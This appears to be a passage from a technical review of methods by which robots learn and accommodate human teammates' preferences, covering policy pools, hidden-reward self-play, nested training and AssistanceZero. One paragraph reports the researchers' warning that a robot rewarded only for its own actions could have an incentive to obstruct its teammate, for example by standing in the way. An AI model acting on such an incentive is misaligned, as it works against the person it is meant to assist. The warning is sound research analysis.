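This is the cross-entropy loss from the start of the section, with each reward total replaced by a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the action's probability. The loss shrinks as the human's action becomes more probable than the robot's. A second loss trains the robot to imitate what the human did during the takeover.

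When the number of predicted states, $L$, is larger, the comparisons cover more of the states the robot will visit, but more of the comparisons are wrong. A driver who swerves left to avoid a parked car would probably still want to swerve a few steps later, but ten steps later the same movement might take the car off the road. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on how far the robot's performance can fall short of the human's. As $L$ grows, the better coverage shrinks one part of the bound, and the additional wrong comparisons increase another. In their driving simulator, four steps worked best.

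After 10,000 steps of training supervised by a real person, who was in control for 2,900 of them, the robot completed 76 per cent of test drives. The best earlier method completed 46 per cent and needed 4,900 steps of human control. The comparisons and the imitation were both necessary. In tests with a trained program as the supervisor, the full method succeeded 81 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent with imitation alone and 4 per cent with comparisons alone.

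These experiments cover safe driving and two other tasks, wiping a table and fitting a ring over a peg, all in simulation. Everyone wants a car not to crash, so the results provide little evidence about preferences that differ between people. The method could in principle learn such preferences if people took over whenever they disliked the driving style. But it has no reward function that a robot could reuse in other tasks, and it assumes that the human always knows and shows the best action.

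### What each kind of feedback costs

The number of comparisons a person has to make depends mostly on how much the robot has to learn. CRED got good estimates from six questions, and Merker and colleagues used ten, because their robots only had to weigh a short list of known features. Bhambri and colleagues needed hundreds because their robots had to fit a neural network to raw positions and movements. A robot can therefore learn from a few questions only after someone has decided which features could matter.

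Merker and colleagues compared the workload of answering their questions with that of guiding a robot arm by hand, using data from an earlier group of 12 people. Physical demand was far lower for questions (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but the difference was not significant, and it almost disappeared when physical demand was excluded (20.1 against 22.7). The study therefore gives no good evidence that comparing two trajectories takes less thought than giving a demonstration.

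A push takes some physical effort and only works for someone within reach of the robot, but it needs no separate teaching session because the robot learns from a correction the person would have wanted to make anyway. A takeover gives the robot more information than a push because the human demonstrates an alternative. But someone has to watch the robot throughout training, even though the predicted path on the screen saves them from having to imagine what it will do next. The easiest case of Bhambri and colleagues demands the most from the teammate, who must supply an action at every step of training, which only a simulated human could do for a million steps.

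A robot could use several of these signals and ask for the easiest ones first. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that earlier methods for combining signals either need prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or use reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both are impractical for a robot that must learn something new while a person holds its arm.

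## Training against a pool of partners with different preferences

A robot that learns from its teammate's pushes or answers can only start adapting once the two have met. A robot can also practise beforehand in simulation with a varied collection of partners, called a *policy pool*. If the pool includes a partner that prefers tomatoes, the robot will already have learned how to work with such a person when it meets one. The pool serves much the same purpose as the worker types that assembly robots learned from recordings, except that programs generate the partners, so nobody has to be recorded.

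### Self-play and fictitious co-play

The simplest way to train without human data is *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat professionals at competitive games. Cooperation is harder in one respect, because a task often has several equally good solutions and both players have to pick the same one. For example, two cooks walking toward each other can pass on either side, as long as they agree on which. Copies of one agent settle on one side, which becomes their *convention*, and never practise the other, so they adapt poorly to partners who learned differently. Training a population of agents together doesn't help much, because they all get higher rewards by playing alike and tend to end up with the same convention.

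Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a two-stage method called *fictitious co-play*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. They kept three versions of each agent: the untrained one, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished one. Separate training runs can arrive at different conventions, and the unfinished versions behave like less skilled players. In the second stage, a new agent learned a best response to all 96 partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

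Including unfinished versions in the training pool made a large difference. When the new agent played with a program that imitated people, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per episode, compared with 4.7 when the pool held only finished agents. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. In an online study with 114 people, the agent scored higher than three others, which had trained by self-play, in a population, and with a model of human play. Participants also preferred it to all three. The model of human play was built from half of 25 recorded games, so the agent that trained with it had little human data to learn from.

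The partners in Strouse and colleagues' pool differ in skill and in how they move around the kitchen, but they all have the same goal. The kitchens serve only tomato soup, and every partner learned to earn points by delivering as much of it as possible.

### An onion robot and a tomato cook

The robot that spoils its teammate's tomato soup with onions was trained with fictitious co-play. When Yu and colleagues ran this method in the kitchen with distant tomatoes, every partner in the pool learned to make onion soup. The robot learned to respond to differences between these partners, but it never trained with one that made tomato soup.

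To measure how much this hurts performance, the researchers wrote a partner program that keeps putting tomatoes in the pot. With this partner, the fictitious co-play robot earned an average reward of 15.6 per episode. Two related methods that reward the pool for variety, *maximum entropy population-based training* (MEP) and *trajectory diversity* (TrajDiv), did hardly better, at 20.1 and 23.3. A bonus for variety can't easily produce a partner that keeps adding tomatoes when every partner is also trained to maximise points.

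*Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that an agent can perform arbitrarily badly if it doesn't adapt to its user. The onion robot shows that training a robot to adapt is not enough if the partners in the pool don't differ in the way that matters.

### A hidden reward for each partner

The remedy of Yu and colleagues, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP), gives partners in the pool rewards of their own. A partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of game events:

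$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w \cdot \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two players' actions, $\phi$ records which events occur and $w$ holds their weights.

The method draws many sets of weights at random. For each set, it trains a pair of agents together, one that maximises the hidden reward and one that maximises the ordinary score. It keeps the first agent as a candidate for the pool and discards the second.

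Many of these partners turn out to be near-duplicates, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour. To find them, the method counts how often each event happens when a partner plays. It scores a set of partners $S$ by the differences between their counts:

$$\mathrm{ED}(S) = \sum_{i,j \in S} \sum_k c_k \left| \mathrm{EC}^{(i)}_k - \mathrm{EC}^{(j)}_k \right|$$

$\mathrm{EC}^{(i)}_k$ is the expected number of times that event $k$ occurs with partner $i$, and $c_k$ stops very frequent events from dominating the sum. Finding the best set would take too long, so the method starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the partner that raises the score most.

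As an invented example, suppose partner A picks up 30 onions and no tomatoes in an average game, B picks up 28 onions and 2 tomatoes, and C picks up 3 onions and 24 tomatoes. If both events have the same $c_k$, A differs from B by 4 and from C by 51. Starting from A, the method adds C, and it leaves B out if the pool only has room for two.

In the experiments, the researchers generated 36 partners with random weights and kept 18. They added 18 score-maximising partners from MEP so that the robot would also work well with people who just want points. The robot trained with partners drawn at random from this combined pool of 36. During training, the part of the learning algorithm that estimates future reward receives the partner's identity, but the robot's policy has to infer it from the partner's behaviour.

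Filtering saved time and improved the results. In two of the three kitchens where the researchers tested this, the robot did worse when they kept all 36 random partners, presumably because the duplicates took up too much of its practice. The variety of partners also made training less stable. When the researchers ran only 50 or 100 games in parallel, training became erratic and broke down in three of the five kitchens. They used 300 parallel games in the main experiments.

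### How well it works with programs and people

With learned models of human players, HSP did slightly better than the other methods in one kitchen and about as well as the best of them in two. The larger gains came with scripted partners that have strong preferences. The researchers checked that none of these scripts matched a partner in the training pool. Some of the average rewards were:

| Kitchen and scripted partner | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
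|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant tomatoes; always adds tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant tomatoes; adds tomatoes half the time, delivers soup the other half | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Long central counter; covers the counters with onions | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Long central counter; covers the counters with dishes | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Many orders; adds tomatoes half the time, delivers soup the other half | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

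The first row is the onion and tomato problem again, where HSP earned about 12 times as much as the next best method. HSP had no advantage in the last row.

Tests with 60 human players, split between the five kitchens, gave similar results. When the players were free to play as they liked, they clearly preferred the HSP robot to the others. When they then tried to score as high as possible in the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the HSP robot added a correct ingredient to a pot that already held tomatoes an average of 1.41 times per game, which none of the other robots did. It added a wrong ingredient 0.21 times, compared with about 0.4 for the others. With people who preferred onions, its average reward was 340, compared with 344 for fictitious co-play, so being prepared for people who cook tomatoes reduced its reward by almost nothing.

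In another kitchen, with many orders and three pots, the HSP robot took an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot, which the other robots largely neglected. Pairs earned 383 with the HSP robot and at most 324 with the others. This gain has less to do with preferences, as a varied pool may just teach a robot to use more of the kitchen.

This method depends on the list of events. The researchers included events for each ingredient, so random weights were bound to produce some partners that prefer tomatoes. If a teammate cares about something that no event records, such as having enough room to move, the pool won't contain a partner with that preference. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events requires knowledge of the task and that training so many partners requires a lot of computing power.

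### Accommodating a preference without adopting it

The final robot trains on the ordinary score, not on its partner's hidden reward. If the partner likes to cover the counters with dishes, a robot that adopted its reward would put dishes there too, while the HSP robot tries to deliver soup despite the clutter. The rewards of 78.5 and 57 in the table measure how well the robots delivered soup with this partner, not how far the partner got what it wanted. The rankings from the free-play stage are better evidence of the latter, since people judged how helpful each robot was to them.

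This design helps when a teammate's odd behaviour is a mistake rather than a preference, because the robot works around the mistake instead of copying it. It works less well when someone would gladly give up points to have the task done their way, because the robot will go along with them only as far as that helps the score.

### Can a hidden reward describe every teammate?

Yu and colleagues support their approach with a lemma about human policies, which give the probability of each human action in each state. According to the lemma, for any such policy there is a hidden reward that makes it part of a *Nash equilibrium*. This means that the human could not increase the hidden reward by changing policy alone, and the robot could not increase the ordinary score by changing policy alone.

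The proof starts by giving the robot a best response to the human policy $\pi$. The robot is then a fixed part of the environment, and it remains to find a reward that makes $\pi$ optimal. The proof adds a bonus to each player's objective for keeping its actions unpredictable, with strength $\alpha$. With this bonus, the best policy takes actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. The proof then works backwards from the probabilities to a reward:

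$$R_w(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a^* \mid s)} + V^*(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right]$$

Here $a^*$ is the human's most likely action in state $s$, $V^*(s)$ is the value of taking it, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The less often the human takes an action, the more the first term lowers its value. The last term cancels the value of the next state, so only the first term affects how actions compare. If someone reaches for a tomato 73 per cent of the time and an onion 27 per cent, then with $\alpha = 1$ the onion is worth one unit less than the tomato.

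The construction works, but it doesn't quite prove the lemma as stated, because the main text defines the equilibrium by expected reward alone, without the bonus for unpredictability. The lemma is trivially true under that definition and has some content only when the bonus is included. If the hidden reward is zero everywhere, every human policy is equally good, so any policy is a best response. No reward could make a 73–27 mixture the only best policy, because always taking one of the two actions would do at least as well.

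The proof also fails for someone who never picks up an onion. It assumes that rewards are bounded, but it takes the logarithm of every action's probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An easy approximate fix is to assume that the person picks up an onion one time in a million, which makes the penalty about $14\alpha$, large but finite.

A theorem based on the lemma shows that, for any small margin, there is a distribution of hidden rewards for which a robot trained with partners drawn from it will perform within that margin of the best possible robot when paired with real people. The theorem gives no method for finding that distribution. Its rewards can also assign any value to any action in any state, whereas HSP uses only weighted sums of events. The good results with tomato cooks are therefore evidence for the choice of events, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

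The lemma covers only people whose behaviour depends on the current state of the game alone. It doesn't cover someone who makes tomato soup for three rounds, notices that the robot keeps bringing onions, and gives in.

### Estimating the partner's reward explicitly

The HSP robot never explicitly estimates what its partner wants. The agents in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also practise beforehand with simulated partners, but they then infer a new partner's reward and try to maximise it, as in an assistance game.

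The inference uses a library of $m$ examples. Each contains an observation $o_j$, the action $a_j$ that a simulated agent took, and the reward function $R_j$ that the agent had trained on. When the real partner takes action $a$ after observation $o$, the method estimates how likely this would be under a candidate reward $R$:

$$\hat p(o, a \mid R) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-d_s^2/2h}\; \frac{e^{-d_r(R,R_j)^2/2h'}}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} e^{-d_r(R,R_l)^2/2h'}}$$

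The distance $d_s$ measures how much the partner's behaviour differs from example $j$, and $d_r$ measures how much two rewards differ. The constants $h$ and $h'$ set how quickly an example loses influence with distance. Each example adds weight to rewards like its own, and adds more if it resembles what the partner has just done. This is *kernel density estimation*, a way to estimate probabilities from nearby examples. The method multiplies the results for all the partner's actions by the prior probability of $R$ to get its belief.

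As an invented example, suppose the reward is a single number for how much a player values attack over safety. The library holds one example from a cautious agent, with a reward of 0.2, and one from an aggressive agent, with a reward of 0.8. The partner's action has a similarity of 0.78 to the aggressive example and 0.11 to the cautious one. If $h'$ is set so that each example gets 88 per cent of the weight for its own reward and 12 per cent for the other, the likelihood of the action is $0.88 \times 0.78 + 0.12 \times 0.11 = 0.70$ under the aggressive reward and 0.19 under the cautious one. Starting from even odds, the belief in the aggressive reward rises to 79 per cent after one such action and 93 per cent after two.

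The Boltzmann rule requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward to find the value of each action. Here the robot only compares the partner's behaviour with stored examples, so the method can be used in games as large as StarCraft.

The policy then takes the inferred reward as an input. Before deployment, the agents learn a policy $\pi(a \mid o, B)$ by practising with simulated partners whose reward weights $B$ vary at random. With a new partner, they use their estimate in place of $B$ and need no further training. The researchers argue for using an unbiased estimate, which would be right on average, rather than the single most probable reward. In the example above, the average reward after one action is 0.67, whereas the most probable one is 0.8.

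Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that learning with the inferred reward leads to the best possible policy, but their proof has a gap because it relies on the estimate being unbiased. They derive this from a result for the limit of infinitely many examples and observations, and an estimate can be right in that limit but still biased after ten observations. If the prior is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the partner's true value is 0.9, early averages will usually be too low. The limiting result also concerns the partner's predicted behaviour, so two rewards that lead to the same behaviour still could not be told apart.

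The agents still did well in tests. In a predator and prey game, partners changed their reward every 20 training periods, and the agents adapted within 5 to 10. In StarCraft, the partners' rewards balanced the health of their own side against damage to the enemy. On one map, the researchers paired their agents with 11 kinds of partner and compared the rewards with those of eight alternatives. Their agents earned about 99 per cent of what the best agent for each partner earned, compared with 89 per cent for an agent with a fixed aggressive style and 77 per cent for the best agent that had trained on many rewards but could not infer the current one.

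All the partners in these tests were trained programs. A person may behave unlike anything in the library. Every candidate reward then gets a very low likelihood, and the choice between them depends on small accidental similarities. The method also needs a list of reward components, as HSP needs a list of events. A robot could instead plan over the teammate's possible goals, which takes more computation but can show when waiting for more evidence is worthwhile.

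### When the partner adapts too

The partners in all these pools keep the same policy throughout training, so the robot often does best by waiting to see what its partner does and then following. Real teammates may be doing the same. If both wait, neither acts. They can also keep swapping choices forever if each copies what the other did last time. For example, if a robot starts with tomatoes and its teammate with onions, the robot switches to onions in the next round and the teammate to tomatoes, so they still don't match.

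*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods for adapting to a partner in a version of Overcooked with three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and each player can reach only one side, so the players have to choose the same salad without speaking. The methods succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes with fixed partners, but in only 35 to 56 per cent with partners that adapted.

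Training two adaptive agents together brings back the weakness of self-play. Agents that trained together succeeded every time with each other but only 18.75 per cent of the time with unfamiliar partners. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together. They had apparently developed signals that only their training partners understood, such as a particular movement.

### Nested training

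Biswas and colleagues train agents in levels, where each level learns from partners that no longer change. Level 0 consists of simple hand-written policies that always make a particular salad. Level 1 agents train with these and learn to adapt to whichever salad their partner makes. The robot, at level 2, trains with a varied set of level 1 agents, so all its partners respond to what it does. Because these partners have stopped learning, they can't develop private signals with the robot.

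This approach is based on the *interactive POMDP*, where the hidden part is a whole model of the teammate, including what the teammate believes about the robot, rather than just the teammate's preference or type as in the POMDPs described so far. Tracking beliefs about beliefs exactly would take far too much computation, so the researchers train a neural network to summarise the history of play and let the policy use that summary. They stop at level 2 because people seldom seem to reason about each other much more deeply than that.

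Level 1 agents learned to wait, and in 85.5 per cent of episodes they committed to a salad only after their fixed partner had. The level 2 robot was not programmed to lead, but it learned to because its partner tended to wait and one of them had to commit first. The robot committed first in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and its partner followed in 84 per cent of those.

To separate the effect of nested training from that of the network, the researchers trained six networks both ways. PACE learns to recognise its training partners, LIAM learns to predict what the partner sees and does, and LIAMx also remembers earlier episodes. LILI predicts how the game will change, the generalist has only a memory, and NestRL is the researchers' own design. These are their success rates with adaptive partners they had not met before:

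| Network | Trained with fixed partners | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |

Every network improved, so the benefit comes from the training partners and doesn't depend on the NestRL design. Each network faced the same test partners after both kinds of training, but different networks had different test partners, so only results in the same row are comparable. The test also favours nested training, because the test partners came from the same training process as the robot's practice partners, with new random starts.

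The nested agents also depended less on familiar partners. They lost between 5 and 28 percentage points when they moved from training partners to strangers, compared with 81 for agents that had trained together. An earlier short paper, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), reported a success rate of 90 per cent against 57.5 for the next best method, but tested with only eight partners. LIAM never succeeded in that test but reached 50 per cent in the later one, so the size of nested training's advantage seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

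Biswas and colleagues also offer a proof that nested training prevents private signals. They define a private signal as a way of playing that works with only one kind of partner, and assume that the robot learns to play perfectly with every partner in a varied set. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition and assumption. The proof is less convincing than the tests with strangers because the assumption is demanding. A robot usually has to spend time finding out who it is playing with, so it can't match one that knew from the start.

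In one study, 25 people each played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL robot and two with PACE. They completed 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). Success tended to rise over the five episodes with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. Participants felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56).

These results are more about coordination than preference. All three salads earned the same reward and the simulated partners had no preference among them, so the robot lost nothing by choosing for them. A person who mildly prefers one salad might follow the robot's lead and make another, and the robot would never learn of that preference.

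A second version of the kitchen tests something closer to a preference. It has six salads, and each partner can make only some of them, much like a person who refuses to make the rest. The robot learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while watching how its partner reacted. Partners took a median of 12 steps to pick up the matching ingredient if they could make the salad, and 29 if they couldn't. After a wrong guess, the robot switched to a suitable salad 61 per cent of the time. Only 21 per cent of those episodes succeeded, but its success rate over all episodes was 77 per cent, compared with at most 41 per cent for the other methods with their usual training.

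A refusal is easier to detect than a mild preference, because a partner who refuses never follows the robot's lead. Biswas and colleagues plan to study teammates who privately prefer one outcome, and Yu and colleagues leave the study of partners who reason about the robot to future work. Researchers could combine the two methods by giving the adaptive partners hidden rewards, so that they sometimes follow the robot and sometimes insist on tomatoes.

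## Predicting the hidden goal and planning with the prediction

A robot that has practised with a pool of partners has already learned how to react when it meets a new teammate. It could also predict what the teammate wants and plan its next moves around the prediction. Fern and colleagues did this for a handful of possible goals by calculating the value of every action under each one, which is impractical when the number of possible goals is vast. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to make the predictions and used a search procedure to plan with them. They tested this in a building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

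### A house that only one player can see

A human and a robot build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell, place a block or break one. The human sees the target house as a transparent blueprint. The robot sees the grid and everything the human does, but not the blueprint. The houses come from a collection that people built in Minecraft for an earlier project. The researchers shrank some of them to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing.

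The hidden parameter $\theta$ represents the whole house. A robot needs to know a lot about the house to add the final decorations but very little to dig a foundation inside an outline, so it can be useful long before it has worked out the details.

Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid $s$ into the target house. The players share the reward

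$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

where $s'$ is the grid after both have acted. The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would pay the players for moving away from the blueprint. Its text gives the intended rule, under which a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1.

### Why the standard algorithm learned to do nothing

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It has an agent play many games, then makes the actions that led to more reward than expected slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. The agent easily built a house when it could see the blueprint, but learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't.

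Suppose that, early in training, a block the robot places has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The average reward for placing it is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, while the reward for doing nothing is zero. Placing blocks has a positive average reward only once the robot's guesses are right more than half the time, but a robot trained with PPO learns to guess only through the rewards for acting. If it stops placing blocks, it loses the experience that would have improved its guesses.

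The rewards are also very noisy, because they include the results of the human's actions and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. A game can last 1,500 steps, so it is hard to tell which action led to a reward.

The researchers tested each robot with a fixed simulated teammate that imitated human players. Alone, this teammate completed 70.8 per cent of the house and used 200 place and break actions. With the basic PPO robot, the pair completed 71.6 per cent, but the robot itself contributed nothing. The best of many variants built 7.2 per cent of the house. It dropped the network's memory, rewarded the robot only for its own actions, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block.

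Laidlaw and colleagues changed the reward to count only the robot's own actions, which reduced noise and encouraged the robot to act, but they warn that this could be dangerous. When the reward is shared, it makes no difference who places a block. When only the robot's blocks count, every block the teammate places is a point the robot can no longer earn, so the robot has a reason to keep the teammate from acting, perhaps by standing in the way. It also loses nothing when the teammate makes a mistake, and it gains a point by repairing one. The researchers don't report that the robot acted on these incentives.

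### Four outputs from one network

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to be able to work out the next position and the reward. In the building game, the next position depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a house the robot can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network reads the history of the game, $h$, and produces four outputs:

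- **Action:** $\pi(a^R \mid h)$, a probability for each action the robot could take.
- **Value:** $\hat V(h)$, the discounted reward the pair can expect from now on.
- **Goal:** $\hat p(\theta \mid h)$, the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house.
- **Next human action:** $\hat p(a^H \mid h)$, a probability for each action the human could take.

The network's goal output is the robot's belief about the target house. Bayes' rule would require a probability for every possible house, whereas the network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action, because the distance to the target adds up cell by cell. But if the house is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network can give each wall cell a 50 per cent chance of stone, and these probabilities can't represent the fact that the cells must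 match. In practice, the network can make up for this during the game, because once the human places a stone block, it recalculates the probabilities from the new history and can raise the probability of stone everywhere.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the practice games that looked like the current one up to this point had stone in a certain cell. The average training penalty for that cell is lowest when the network's output for stone is exactly 70 per cent. With enough practice, the output should therefore approach the probability that Bayes' rule would give, even though no one programs the rule into the network, at least for houses and teammates like those in training.

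### Planning through imagined moves

The robot chooses its actions by *Monte Carlo tree search*. It imagines an action of its own, a human action, the resulting grid, and so on, and builds up a tree of possible futures by repeating this many times (100 per move in training). At each point in the tree, it tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

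$Q(h,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $N(h,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has tried action A 12 times, B three times and C once. A has an average result of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5 from the network, B has 0.5 and 0.4, and C has 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives A a score of 0.75, B 0.90 and C 0.40. The search tries B next, even though A has a higher average result, because B has had few trials and its average and probability are close to A's.

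After picking an action for the robot, the search draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the new grid. It then estimates the reward in two parts:

$$\hat R = \sum_\theta R^H(s,a^H;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h') + \sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h)$$

Here $R^H$ and $R^R$ are the rewards from the human's and the robot's actions, and $h'$ is the history after both have acted. The human has seen the blueprint, so the human's action is evidence about the house, and the search scores it with the updated belief. If the robot gave stone a 40 per cent chance in some cell and the imagined human puts stone there, the updated probability might be 95 per cent. The search then scores the human's block at 0.9, whereas the earlier belief would have given −0.2. The robot's action reveals nothing new about the house, so the search can score it with the earlier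 belief, which gives a steadier estimate.

When the search reaches a point it hasn't visited, it uses the value output as an estimate of everything that would follow. It then passes the result back up the tree and updates the averages. After the search, the robot favours the actions that the search tried most often.

Because each imagined human action changes the belief further down the tree, the search can find that waiting is worthwhile. If the robot is 55 per cent sure that a wall is wood, placing a wooden block now earns 0.1 on average. If the human's next move is sure to settle the question, waiting one step and then placing the right block earns 0.95 with the paper's discount factor. Fern and colleagues' formula would also favour waiting here, but it would favour it just as strongly if the human's next move revealed nothing, because it assumes that all doubt vanishes after the next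 step.

### The training loss

The network trains on games that the robot plays using this search. For a stretch of $n$ steps, training reduces

$$
\begin{aligned}
L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\;&\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_t^{\mathrm{search}} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\right) + \lambda_2\left(\hat V(h_t) - G_t\right)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \\
&+ \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\right) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a_t^H \mid h_t)\Big]
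\end{aligned}
$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The $\lambda$s are weights.

The $\lambda_1$ term pulls the action output towards the search's choices. Those choices are usually better than the network's first guess, so learning to predict them gives later searches a better starting point. The $\lambda_2$ term compares the value output with $G_t$, the discounted reward the pair went on to earn.

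The $\lambda_3$ term trains the goal prediction. If the network assigns the true block in a cell a probability of 70 per cent, the penalty for that cell is 0.36. If it assigns only 10 per cent, the penalty is 2.30. The $\lambda_5$ term trains the prediction of the human's next action in the same way.

The goal output tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers added the $\lambda_4$ term. It penalises the network for moving away from $\hat p_t(\theta)$, the prediction it made when the game was played. The term's weight rises from 0 to 30 during training. Without it, the robot built 18 per cent of the house instead of 25, though the margins of error overlap. When the network's memory was removed, the robot contributed nothing.

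This loss avoids the problem PPO had because the goal prediction improves whenever the human does something informative, even if the robot stands still. The robot can start placing blocks once its predictions are good enough. But the $\lambda_3$ term requires the true house as its label. A simulator can supply that for every practice game, while a robot training with real people would first have to find out which house each person had wanted.

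### Results with a fixed teammate

Each robot played 1,000 games with the same simulated teammate, on houses that had not appeared in training:

| Robot | House completed | Human place and break actions | Built by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

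With AssistanceZero, the teammate took 21 per cent fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. After training, the robot no longer needed to search (last row), because its action output already reflected what it could learn from searching.

AssistanceZero received more training than PPO in the comparison. Calculated from the paper's settings, it trained for about 8.2 million steps of play and PPO for 4.9 million, and it also did far more computation per step. Its policy is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the method as performing well in practice, and note that provably optimal learning had remained an open problem.

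### Choosing a teammate to practise with

The quality of the goal prediction depends on the simulated teammate that provides the evidence, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build houses alone by maximising the reward. One used PPO with a bonus for unpredictability, which approximates the Boltzmann rule, and the other used AlphaZero. Three learned by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions. The recordings came from 18 games by five people, nine played alone and nine with an experienced player as assistant. The last three used *piKL*, which runs a tree search for rewarding actions but starts from the imitation network's predictions of what a person would do.

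The researchers scored each model by its *cross-entropy* with real play, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better. They also measured how fast each model built alone. These are the results for the two reward-maximising models and for the imitation and piKL models that used all 18 games:

| Simulated teammate | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
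|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, the imitation model typically assigned a probability of about 15 per cent to a person's next action, and piKL assigned 14 per cent. AlphaZero assigned about 0.1 per cent and PPO about five in a million. The reward-maximising models also built much faster than people do.

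The pure imitator predicts single actions best but builds too slowly. The researchers suspect that its small errors add up, because one odd move leads to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the next prediction is worse. The search in piKL brings a builder that has strayed in this way back to the task. The constant $c$ in the formula above sets the balance between reward and imitation. With $c$ at 10 the model built faster than people, at 50 more slowly, and at 30 close to their pace.

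The researchers then trained a robot with each of the eight models and tested each robot with all eight. The piKL models produced the best robots overall, and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. The researchers chose the piKL model trained on all the recordings because it predicted people almost as well as pure imitation, built at a human pace, and produced a robot that also worked with other partners. That last test is biased towards the chosen model, since six of the eight test partners came from the same recordings.

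piKL has a limitation that matters for teamwork. When it plans, it assumes that the other player will do nothing. Any tendency to build in a way that helps the robot guess the house has to come from the recordings, because the search would never find a reason for it.

### Sixteen people and four ways to build

For the study with real people, the researchers also trained a robot by imitation. They generated 10,000 games with the imitation model, hid the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the builder's moves. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of the experienced human assistant. With the piKL teammate, this robot built 2.9 per cent of the house and AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. The teammate needed 245 actions working alone, 241 with the imitation-trained robot and 179 with AssistanceZero. The fine-tuning used only nine recorded games, so the result doesn't show how well imitation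 would do with plenty of data.

Sixteen people were each given a different house to build, which none of the assistants had seen. Each person built their house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained robot, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint either. The order varied to spread out the effect of practice, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

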